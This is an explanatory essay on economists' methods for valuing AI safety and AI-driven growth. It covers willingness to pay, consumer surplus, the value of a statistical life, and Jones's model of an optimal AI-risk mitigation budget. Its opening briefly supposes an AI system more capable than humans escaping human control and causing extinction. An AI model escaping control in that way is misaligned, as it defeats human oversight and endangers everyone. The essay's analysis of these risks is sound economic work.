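# How economists estimate what AI safety and AI-driven growth are worth

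## Total value, marginal value and what is being measured

Economists have begun to estimate the money value of lowering the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, and of the extra output and welfare that AI brings. By a catastrophe they mostly mean the death of a large part or all of humanity, which might happen if people used AI to design a virus or if an AI system more capable than any human escaped human control. The benefits range from a chatbot that saves an office worker an hour to an economy in which machines do most of the work. Much of this has no market price, because nobody can buy a lower chance of extinction and many people use chatbots for free. Economists therefore have to infer the values from surveys or from what people pay to be safer in other parts of life.

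Economists estimate both the total and the marginal value of AI and AI safety, and people often confuse the two. Total value is what the whole amount of something is worth compared with having none of it, such as the value of eliminating the risk altogether or of having AI at all. Marginal value is what one more unit is worth, given how much there is already, such as the value of the next dollar of safety work or the next unit of AI. A society can consistently place an enormous total value on safety and a tiny marginal value on the next safety project.

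In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate the total value of AI safety. They compare a world in which transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy) brings a risk of extinction with one in which the good outcome is certain but people give up a fraction of their consumption every year, forever. The largest fraction people would accept is the value of removing the entire risk. The model assumes that this payment eliminates the risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity invests far too little in AI safety. They may be right, but their conclusion also requires that spending more than we do today would reduce the risk.

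Charles Jones makes that premise explicit in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The paper separates what people would pay to eliminate the mitigable risk (the part that spending could remove) from the effectiveness of spending (the share of that part which a given budget removes). In his model, the budget is best when taking a further dollar from consumption would lower people's welfare by exactly as much as the resulting cut in risk would raise it. If spending barely reduces the risk, the best budget can be zero, even for people who would pay a great deal to eliminate it.

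### One demand curve

The basic measure in these estimates is willingness to pay (WTP), the most that a person or society would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least compensation for which someone would give up a benefit or bear a harm. The two can differ because what a person has limits their WTP but not their WTA, and the gap may be very wide for a serious risk of death. Official usage can obscure this difference. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (2024) uses "willingness to pay" for both.

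An invented example shows how WTP, price and value fit together. Suppose that a person buys hours of AI assistance each month, and that the price in dollars at which she buys a given quantity is

price = 10 − quantity.

At a price of 10 she buys nothing, at 5 she buys five hours, and at 2 she buys eight. The line slopes down because, as EPA explains, a person will pay less for each additional unit of a good. Her total WTP for a quantity is the area under the line up to that quantity, or 10 × quantity − quantity² ÷ 2. Consumer surplus is that total minus what she actually pays.

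| Quantity | Price | Spending | Total WTP | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

In the row with eight hours, the price is 2, so she spends 16. The first hour is worth 9.50 to her, the second 8.50, and so on down to 2.50 for the eighth. These add up to 48, so her surplus is 32.

Suppose an analyst sees only the price and the quantity, multiplies them, and reports that AI assistance is worth 16 dollars a month to this customer. He has valued all eight hours at the value of the last one, so his estimate is a third of the true total of 48 dollars. The opposite error is to value an additional hour at the average. Someone who knows the total may divide it by eight, get 6 dollars an hour, and offer her a ninth hour for 4 dollars as a bargain. But the ninth hour is worth only 1.50 to her,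 so she would be right to refuse.

A grantmaker who finds that the next AI safety project would do only modest good may wrongly infer that the field as a whole does little. The opposite error, inferring marginal value from total value, is probably more tempting. Someone making it divides a huge value for avoiding extinction by the small sum the world spends on safety, and treats the result as the return on the next dollar. Marginal value also need not fall at every level of safety spending. A half-built bridge carries no traffic, so the last span adds more value than the first, and the same would be true of a research programme that is useful only when complete.

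The distinction between total and marginal value solved the old puzzle of why water is cheap and diamonds are expensive, even though people cannot live without water and can easily live without diamonds. Cowen's *The Marginal Revolution* (2026) credits the first known solution to Galileo, who pointed out in 1632 that if soil were as scarce as jewels, a prince would give a heap of diamonds for enough earth to plant a jasmine in a little pot. Economists overlooked the point until the early 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger, in three different countries, built a theory of prices on it. Most people already have plenty of water, so they buy it far down its demand curve, where one more glass is worth almost nothing to them. They have few diamonds, so they buy them near the top of the demand curve, where one more is still worth a lot.

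Surveys can investigate total value by asking people about losing a good entirely. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis, Eggers and colleagues (2026) ask American adults how much money they would want for giving up all AI chatbots for a month. The answer should measure surplus and not total WTP because, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains on its page *What is generative AI worth?*, a person who gives up a good also stops paying for it. The customer in the example would lose 48 dollars' worth of assistance but save 16 dollars, so a payment of 32 dollars would leave her no worse off. Her answer would not show how much she would pay for a ninth hour.

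Many of the estimates concern a change in price, or in the time a task takes, and the same two errors arise there in another form. If the price of AI assistance falls from 6 to 2 and the customer goes from four hours to eight, her surplus rises from 8 to 32, a gain of 24. An analyst who multiplies the price cut of 4 by the old quantity gets 16, which is too low, and one who uses the new quantity gets 32, which is too high. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the same two calculations as lower and upper bounds on the true gain, with hours of work in place of dollars. They point out that the estimate based on the new quantity can be too high by any factor for "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would have done without AI because they took too long, but which people do in large numbers once AI makes them quick. One of the two researchers began to build personal apps with an AI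 coding tool, each of which would once have taken months. They argue that it would be a mistake to credit him with months of extra output. He had built almost no such apps before, which is evidence that they were never worth much to him compared with the time they took.

### Why GDP is not a measure of value

Gross domestic product, or GDP, adds up the goods and services that a country produces in a year at their market prices, so it corresponds to the spending column of the table. The customer adds 16 dollars to GDP whether she buys two hours at 8 dollars or eight hours at 2 dollars, although her surplus is 2 dollars in the first case and 32 in the second. If the assistant becomes free, she uses ten hours and her surplus reaches its maximum of 50 dollars, but her spending adds nothing to GDP. Statisticians adjust GDP for price changes, which solves part of this problem, but they have no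 earlier price to work from when a good is new or has always been free.

GDP does not measure welfare either, and it was built for another purpose. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists some of what it omits, such as unpaid care for children and the elderly or the value of cleaner air and safer streets. Some harms raise GDP, since people pay for repairs after an accident or a flood. The omission is severe for catastrophe risk, because GDP is the same in a year when the chance of extinction halves as in a year when it doubles, provided that people produce the same things. Economists still quote safety budgets as a percentage of GDP, which is fine as long as they use it only to show how large the budget is. GDP does not measure what a society stands to lose, which includes the value that people place on staying alive.

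### Complements and substitutes

The value of a good also depends on what other goods are available. Two goods are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a car is worth little without petrol, and beyond a certain point cheaper petrol does not help a family with only one car. Two goods are substitutes if more of one makes the other less valuable. A household with a fridge full of margarine, for instance, will not pay much for butter.

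Tasks at work can be complements in the same way. If an AI system writes a program in minutes but a colleague still needs a day to review it, the review becomes the weak link, the task that limits total output however fast the others become. Where tasks are substitutes, people can spend more time on the tasks AI has made easier, and the gain depends on how well those tasks replace the others.

An example in Cunningham (2026), *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, shows how much the estimated gain from a price cut can depend on whether it is valued at old or new purchases. Suppose someone learns to turn lead into gold and the price of gold falls by 99%. A household that used to spend almost nothing on gold seems to gain almost nothing if the price cut is valued at its old purchases. But suppose it now spends 1% of its income on things made of gold. These would have cost a full year's income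 at the old price, so at the new purchases the household seems to have become about twice as rich. It has not, because it bought gold as a cheap substitute for steel and bronze and would never have paid a year's income for the difference. Cunningham doubts that a single number for how readily people substitute one metal for another would be enough to measure the gain, because they might start to substitute only once gold was very cheap. A realistic estimate needs the whole demand curve.

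Safety projects can be substitutes or complements for one another. Two teams that search the same model for the same flaw are substitutes, so the second adds little. A team that finds flaws and a team that knows how to repair them are complements. The value of the next dollar spent on safety therefore depends on what everyone else is funding.

### What counts as safety spending, and who has to decide

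There is no agreed definition of AI safety spending. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of donors and laboratories, counts only research that aims to reduce the risks of advanced AI, such as extinction. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the field, uses a wider category. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and founding organisations) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on the way for 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives $409 million for the same donor in 2025, which matches the sum of two of the donor's funds, one of them for global catastrophic risks more generally. The bulletin describes its numbers as best guesses and notes that some money may be counted twice, as when one fund gives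 to another.

Governments define the category even more broadly. The British budget of autumn 2026 included more than £415 million for "AI security". techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before their release, £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities, and £60 million for a national cyber shield. The institute's share is about 29%. An estimate of the return on "AI safety spending" could refer to the institute alone, the whole package, or something narrower than either.

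A finance ministry is almost always deciding on an increment of spending. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and its American equivalent's at $10 million. When the British government announced the extra £120 million on October 24, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the total value of avoiding an AI catastrophe was only one input to the decision. The ministry also needed some idea of what the institute would do with the money that it could not already do. HM Treasury makes the official case in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), where it treats safety and growth as complements and argues that the economy will gain from AI only if infrastructure, public services and firms can withstand the threats that come with it.

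Donors face the same kind of choice and sometimes state the margin explicitly. A foundation can set a threshold as a multiple of the good a dollar does in some benchmark use, then fund the grants that meet it. According to the post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, Coefficient Giving lowered its threshold this year from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times. The least valuable grant it will now make does half as much good per dollar as before, though its average grant may do far more than that.

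An AI laboratory has limited researchers and compute, so using them for safety tests leaves less of both for building a more capable model. That forgone work is an opportunity cost, which EPA defines as the next best alternative use of a resource. Outsiders can seldom look it up as a sum of money, and Manifund's tables, which cover donors, leave it out.

Whether to slow AI development down is a harder decision than any of these, because the benefits of AI must be weighed too. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. In his 2025 paper, he takes the arrival of AI as given and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. Choosing between AI with its risk and no AI at all requires total values on both sides. A government considering a one-year delay instead needs to know the value of the benefits that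 would come a year later and how much risk the extra year of work would remove. Jones also counts forgone output as a kind of spending, and he describes the economic activity that Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic that way. By that accounting, a slowdown would also be safety spending, although it would not appear in any budget.

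## Putting a price on a small risk of death

People often trade money against small risks of death. Some take dangerous jobs because they pay more, and others pay extra for a safer car. Economists use such choices to calculate the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut.

Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, even though each person has priced only a small reduction in risk and not a whole life.

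Economists then apply the same rate to larger risks. One per cent of $10 million is $100,000, so removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person. Jones starts from this calculation in his 2025 paper. For 330 million Americans, the total is $33 trillion (own arithmetic). Economists observe this rate at risks of around 1 in 10,000, however, and people may not pay at the same rate to remove a risk of 1 in 100.

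### Where the VSL comes from

American agencies estimate the VSL mainly from wages. Economists compare the pay of workers whose jobs differ in danger but are otherwise as similar as possible, and attribute the remaining difference in pay to the danger. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives servicing nuclear reactors and flying new planes as examples of risky work. If an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 comes with an extra $1,000 in pay, the VSL is again $10 million. Economists can also look at what people pay for bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, or ask a representative sample of citizens what they would pay for a given cut in risk. European agencies tend to prefer surveys.

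All of these methods have weaknesses. A dangerous job may also be dirty or far from home, and the people who take it may mind danger less than most. Surveys avoid these problems, but respondents do not have to pay. Unsurprisingly, the results vary. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, cite estimates of $9 million to $11 million from airbag rules and used-car prices, $9 million to $13 million from the job choices of married couples, and only $3 million to $4 million from soldiers' decisions to re-enlist. Across the literature, they find the VSL is usually 3 to 10 times what a person earns or consumes in a lifetime, averaging about 7.

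Some economists instead look back at projects that governments have funded and divide the cost by the number of lives saved. *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, reports results from $45,000 to $18.3 million per life. These figures show what governments chose to pay, which may differ greatly from what their citizens would have paid.

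The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. It adjusts the figure for changes in prices and real incomes. For 2021 it used $11.8 million. According to Shulman and Thornley, the equivalent figures that year were about $12.2 million at EPA and $12.1 million at the Department of Health and Human Services. The round $10 million is somewhat below these official figures. At $14.2 million, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $142,000 a person (own arithmetic).

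### Accelerators and asteroids

Richard Posner, an American judge who often applied economics to law, used the VSL to assess catastrophes in a 2004 book. One of his cases was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine on Long Island that smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people feared it would produce "strange matter" that could destroy the Earth.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) retraces Posner's calculation. Wage studies suggested a value of about $5 million per life, but Posner cut it to $50,000 because he thought people care disproportionately less about extremely small risks. He multiplied this by six billion people to get $300 trillion, doubled it as a "crude adjustment" for future lives, and discounted the resulting $600 trillion to $500 trillion. He assumed a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster in each of ten years, or about 1 in a million overall, which makes the expected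 loss $500 million. With research benefits of $2.1 billion and costs of $1.7 billion, the experiment would have produced a gain of $400 million without the risk, but including the expected loss turned this into a net loss of $100 million.

Johnson shows how easily this result changes. Posner admitted that his figure for the research benefits was arbitrary. When Johnson raised it from $250 million a year to $350 million and lowered the value of a life to $35,000, the loss became a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out the doubling for future lives, but including it would still leave a gain of about $950 million (own arithmetic). Most of the change comes from the higher research benefits.

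He also objects to cutting the value of a life from $5 million to $50,000. He argues that a life is not worth less when the risk to it is small, because death is the same loss whether the odds were one in a billion or one in three. If people pay disproportionately less to avoid tiny risks, he thinks they are being irrational and that cost-benefit analysis should not copy them. At $5 million a life, the death of everyone now alive would cost $30 quadrillion. At Posner's odds, the expected loss is $30 billion before discounting (own arithmetic), which makes the experiment look indefensible.

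Johnson is probably right about the cut, but not for the reason he gives. A rational person's willingness to pay per unit of risk can change with the size of the risk because her money is limited, but this matters only when the risk is large. When the risk is tiny, the payment is tiny too, and in the standard theory she would pay a thousandth as much to avoid a thousandth of the risk. Posner needed evidence that people behave differently at odds of one in ten million, and he seems to have had only a conjecture.

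According to Insurance Journal (2017), he put the cost of an asteroid strike at $3 quadrillion and its yearly probability at 1 in 250,000, so the expected cost is $12 billion a year. The cost of the strike is five times what he assigned to human extinction in an accelerator accident (own arithmetic), presumably because he used a higher price per life for a likelier event. The article concludes that $50 million a year is much too little to spend on asteroid defence. That may be true, but the $12 billion covers the entire risk, and extra spending should be compared only with the part it would remove.

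### With and without future generations

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, also used asteroids as his example, but he counted all the people who would live in the future if humanity survived. He argued that, because of these future people, preventing even a very improbable extinction could have a high expected value. Newberry later built on this analysis in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, and points out that the plan whose cost-effectiveness Matheny estimated was hypothetical.

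Counting future people can matter more than every other assumption. Johnson supposes that six billion people live on Earth at any time for the next five billion years and that a year of life is worth $129,000. Extinction then costs $3.87 septillion (3.87 × 10²⁴ dollars), more than 100 million times the $30 quadrillion for people now alive (own arithmetic). At that value, a precaution could pass a cost-benefit test even if it were ruinously expensive and barely reduced the risk.

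Shulman and Thornley think governments should not use this argument, because most voters have limited concern for future generations and would reject the sacrifices it demands. They also think it is a mistake to count future lives when estimating a project's cost per life saved and then compare that estimate with thresholds from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They cite Matheny as an example. In their own work, they calculate how much the American government should pay for the benefit of its own citizens.

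They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risks over the next century at 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. Combined, these give a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in the century, or about 1.85% in a decade. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe would kill more than half of them. Each American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

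The precautions they recommend include monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, developing vaccines and protective equipment, reducing the risk of nuclear war and funding AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit can be calculated in five steps.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
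|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 5/9 × 0.1 points | about 0.055 points |
| American lives saved on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value if the cut came this year | × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if it comes in ten years | ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans now alive | × 80% | $517 billion |

Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. The $7 million is the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, and 7% is the highest discount rate the government told its agencies to use. They consider a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With those values, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

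The risk cut is the weakest input. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This seems plausible but is only a judgement. With the other inputs at their cautious values, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points (own arithmetic), so it would not be worth its cost if it worked half as well as they assume. The result also depends on the value placed on a healthy year of life. At $100,000, they calculate a benefit of $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American analysts often cite, the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth (own arithmetic). Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold outdated, and they believe that many of the individual measures would be worth their cost even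 at $50,000.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. Most of the rest would go towards preventing pandemics. That spending can also be justified by the damage from pandemics like Covid-19, which happen about once a century, but there is no comparable historical record for AI catastrophes. The AI spending may well be the best value in the package, but the result for the whole package does not show that.

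### Why the rate fails for large risks

Martin and Pindyck point out that valuing every American life at the VSL gives a total of about $3,000 trillion. That is almost four times their estimate of the present value of everything the country will produce in the next 40 years, which is about $800 trillion. Americans could not pay such a sum, although each might pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death.

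The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a marginal rate. In Martin and Pindyck's formula, it is the utility a person would lose by dying divided by the utility of an extra dollar, as long as her risk of death is close to zero. Simply multiplying the VSL by the reduction in risk does not account for the fact that each further dollar is harder to give up as she pays for more safety and has less left to live on.

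An example shows how much difference it makes (the figures here and in the table are own arithmetic). Suppose that a woman consumes 1 unit a year and that the curvature of her utility, θ, is 2. The utility of consuming *c* in a year is then a constant minus 1/*c*. Suppose also that the rest of her life is worth 180 years of consumption to her. With a VSL of $10 million, this means that she consumes about $55,600 a year. If she gives up a fraction *x* of one year's consumption, her utility falls by 1/(1 − *x*) − 1, which equals *x*/(1 − *x*). The most she would pay to remove a risk is the *x* at which this loss equals the gain in safety:

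*x* ÷ (1 − *x*) = 180 × risk

For a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8, so *x* = 1.8 ÷ 2.8, or about 64%. Multiplication gives 180% of a year's consumption, which is more than she has. If she can spread the payment evenly over ten years, she bears the loss ten times, so *x*/(1 − *x*) is only 0.18 and she would give up about 15% of her consumption each year. This calculation leaves out discounting, saving and borrowing.

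| Risk removed | Simple multiplication (% of one year's consumption) | Most she would pay in a single year | Most she would pay each year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 180% | 64% | 15% |
| 10% | 1,800% | 95% | 64% |

Multiplying the risk by the VSL is almost exactly right for a risk of 1 in 10,000, the size at which economists measure the VSL. At 1%, the error depends on how long she has to pay. Multiplication gives $100,000, while she would pay about $36,000 in a single year or $85,000 in total over ten years, so $100,000 is a tolerable approximation if she can spread the payments out that long. At 10%, multiplication gives $1 million, but she would pay only about $53,000 in one year or $357,000 over ten.

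Shulman and Thornley's calculation passes this test because it concerns a cut of only 0.055 percentage points in each person's risk. Multiplying the VSL by that cut would overstate its value to her by about 10% if she paid in one year, and by about 1% if she paid over ten (own arithmetic). It is much riskier to use the VSL to value removing an entire AI risk of 10% or more.

The percentages depend on the assumed curvature of the utility function. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), she would give up about 83% of a single year's consumption to remove the 1% risk, not 64% (own arithmetic). Both assumptions fit a VSL measured at tiny risks equally well, so it cannot be used to tell which is right.

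The price also depends on whether she is paying to avoid a risk or being paid to accept one. Suppose someone offers her extra consumption for one year if she accepts a new 1% risk of death. With θ = 2, even unlimited consumption in that year would raise her utility by less than 1, and she would need a gain of 1.8, so no offer would be enough. If the compensation were spread over ten years, she would accept about 22% more consumption a year (own arithmetic). For tiny risks, willingness to pay and willingness to accept are nearly equal.

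The gap helps explain why economists have disagreed about whether the VSL is too high or too low for a large risk. Posner thought that people might demand an infinite amount to face a one-in-two chance of death, which is a claim about willingness to accept. In a 2019 draft of *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck expected that people would pay "much more" than the VSL to avoid certain death. A year later they wrote only that the amount "might be" much more, and cited a study by Hugonnier and colleagues that found the opposite. In that study the VSL was about $8.4 million, but people would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death, which makes sense if most people do not have $8.4 million.

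A person who already faces a high risk of death has less reason to save money, since she would have little use for it if she died. This does push her VSL up. But if she faces a 10% risk and doesn't care what happens to her money after her death, the effect raises her VSL by only about 11% (own arithmetic), far too little to offset the limits of her budget.

### Turning deaths into lost consumption

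Martin and Pindyck avoid most of the error by using the VSL only to work out what permanent fall in consumption would be as bad for a person as dying. Suppose the VSL is seven times lifetime consumption and curvature is 2. Normal consumption of 1 gives a utility of −1, and death lowers utility by 7, to −8. Consuming an eighth of the normal amount also gives a utility of −8, so death is as bad as permanently losing about 88% of consumption.

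The same method works for a population. If a catastrophe kills 5% of people at random and the survivors consume as much as before, the average loss is 5% of 7, or 0.35. Average utility falls to −1.35, as it would if everyone consumed 1/1.35 of the normal amount, a drop of 26%. If 10% die, the equivalent drop is 41%. Multiplying the deaths by seven would have given 35% and 70%. The general formula, with *s* for the VSL as a multiple of lifetime consumption, is

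equivalent drop = 1 − [1 + (θ − 1) × *s* × share killed]^(1/(1 − θ))

They then put this into a model in which pandemics strike at random. In the low-risk version, a pandemic comes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population, roughly the death rate of the 1918–19 influenza. In the high-risk version, pandemics are twice as frequent. With curvature of 3, people would give up about 10% of their consumption every year, forever, to eliminate the low risk, and about 18% to eliminate the high risk. These figures partly reflect the threat of economic collapses, which the model also includes. Without that threat, the low-risk figure is at least 5% to 10% depending on the curvature, or around $1 trillion a year for the United States in 2018.

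The result is sensitive to the VSL. Reducing *s* from 7 to 3 cuts the willingness to pay roughly in half, but even with *s* at 2 or 3, it is about 4% to 9% of consumption. For comparison, the entire budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion in 2018.

Applying this method to AI would require changing it. Martin and Pindyck justify using the VSL by noting that even a severe pandemic is a small risk for each individual, which may not be true of AI. Their model also assumes that most people survive, and it counts the benefit that heirs get from a dead person's money. If everyone dies there are no heirs, so human extinction could be worse than the same number of separate deaths, even to people who care only about those now alive.

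### The comparison with charities

Readers of Jones's paper have objected that charities save lives for far less than the VSL. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, recommends some that can save a life in a poor country for about $5,000. A VSL of $10 million is 2,000 times that amount. The $100,000 that one American might pay to remove a 1% risk of her own death could save about 20 people in poor countries.

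But the VSL measures what people at risk would pay for their own safety, not the lowest cost of saving a life. Martin and Pindyck make a similar point about pandemics, which may cost much less to prevent than society would be willing to pay. If a project could remove a 1% risk of death for $100 a person, people who valued that reduction at $100,000 should gladly pay. Their own safety would be worth just as much to them even if charities could save other people's lives cheaply.

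The objection is stronger when it comes from a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible anywhere in the world. She can ignore the VSL and should compare the cost of saving a life through the charity with the cost of saving one by preventing catastrophes. The package that Shulman and Thornley propose would cost up to $400 billion and save 181,500 Americans on average, or about $2.2 million each. That is a good price by the standards of an American agency, but far more than the charity needs to save a life. The package would also protect people in other countries, however. Cutting the risk of an event that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives on average, at $80,000 each, and a cut of 0.5 points lowers the cost to $16,000 (own arithmetic). The charity is still cheaper. The donor would prefer to spend on preventing catastrophes only if she could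 fund just the most effective parts of the package or if she placed some value on future generations.

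## From willingness to pay to a safety budget

Charles Jones's model calculates a safety budget from willingness to pay and the effectiveness of spending. The figures below come from his detailed March 2025 draft unless another version is named.

### Consumption now or survival later

In the model, people live through one period of several years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. During the period they divide their income *y* between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*, which is spending that lowers the probability of extinction, δ(*x*). If they survive, the rest of their lives is worth *V* in utility, and they discount it by a factor β because it lies in the future. They choose *x* to maximise

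u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

At the best budget, the following first-order condition holds:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility people lose by giving up one more dollar of consumption, and the right side is what the resulting cut in risk is worth to them.

Jones rearranges this condition to give the share of income, *s*, that goes to mitigation:

s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity of risk × risk × value of life

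The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, which means that 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999% or less. He assumes a risk of 1% and values an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption, the ratio used in the previous section. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so *s* is also about 1.8% of GDP. In the January 2025 version, Jones called it "likely optimal" to spend at least this much, but by March he wrote only that it "could be optimal".

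The elasticity is the least well supported of the three factors. In the slides for *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari puts two question marks over its value of 0.01. The elasticity also changes with the amount people already spend, so a proper budget requires an assumption about how risk changes across all levels of spending.

### How spending lowers the risk

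Jones assumes this relation:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx)

Here δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that spending could remove, so φδ0 is the mitigable risk. *N* is the number of people who each spend *x*, and α determines how effective their spending is.

Because the form is exponential, each additional equal amount of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining mitigable risk. At Jones's baseline, half of a 1% risk is mitigable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that mitigable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%. Spending another year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5%.

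Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction removed by spending one year's GDP. If the danger is *T* years away, people can spend for *T* years, so αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ). At the baseline of *T* = 10 and ξ = 0.5, αN = 10 × 0.693 = 6.93.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without mitigation (δ0) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove (φ) | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
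| Share of the mitigable risk removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Curvature of utility (θ) | 2 | fixed |
| Discount factor per year | 0.99 | fixed |
| Value of future generations | 0 | fixed |

Jones lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million because people who survive the danger will be ten years older. His average American is 40 and has 40 years left to live, so in ten years she will have 30. After discounting, her remaining life is worth about 122 years of consumption. Jones treats GDP and consumption as equal.

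With these numbers, the first-order condition becomes

exp(6.93 × s) = 6.93 × 0.5% × 122 × (1 − s)²

The numbers on the right multiply to about 4.23, and the last term is squared because the curvature is 2. At *s* = 0.158 both sides equal about 3, so the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

Lashkari doubts that mitigation can be separated from AI development in this way, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI advances. Jones takes income as given, so the model leaves out the loss if safety measures delay the benefits of AI.

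### What budgets come out

Jones changes one input at a time and solves the equation again.

| Case | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Spending could remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the mitigable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
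| A year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Modest altruism towards future people | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Halving the risk gives the same 8.3% budget as halving the value of life, because the two enter the equation only as a product. People spend less than at the baseline if mitigation works badly, because each dollar reduces the risk only a little, but they also spend less if it works very well, because a smaller sum achieves most of the possible reduction.

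For the altruistic case, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population. He values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American today, who is already about 40. Adding this generation nearly doubles the budget, even though it is tiny compared with the trillions of future people some philosophers count.

Jones then draws all the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times from the ranges in the first table. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. With modest altruism, the average rises to 18.4%, and the best budget is zero in only 15.0% of the runs. If the risk can be anything up to 10%, the average is 20.7%, and the best budget is zero in 12.8% of the runs.

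The 65.1% depends on ranges that Jones chose himself and on his giving every value within them equal weight, so it is not the probability that a budget of 1% of GDP is justified. A government also has to choose one budget without knowing which of the 10 million cases it is in, and the best single choice may differ from the average of the best budgets across those cases.

### When the best budget is zero

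People should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs. Jones's approximate condition for this is

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where WTP is what people would pay to remove the entire mitigable risk, in years of GDP. At the baseline, WTP is 0.5% × 122, or about 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 and spending is worthwhile. If the mitigable share or the effectiveness were a fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The same is true if the risk is 0.1% and not 1%.

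With the smaller mitigable share, for example, people would give up 12% of a year's income to remove the whole mitigable risk, but spending a full year's income would remove only half of it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, likewise says the zeros occur where the risk is negligible or efforts to reduce it would be ineffective.

### Covid and asteroids as benchmarks

Jones supports these large numbers by pointing to the response to the Covid-19 pandemic. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, people in the United States limited their economic activity, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Jones argues that if the risk from AI is at least that large, a comparable effort could be worthwhile.

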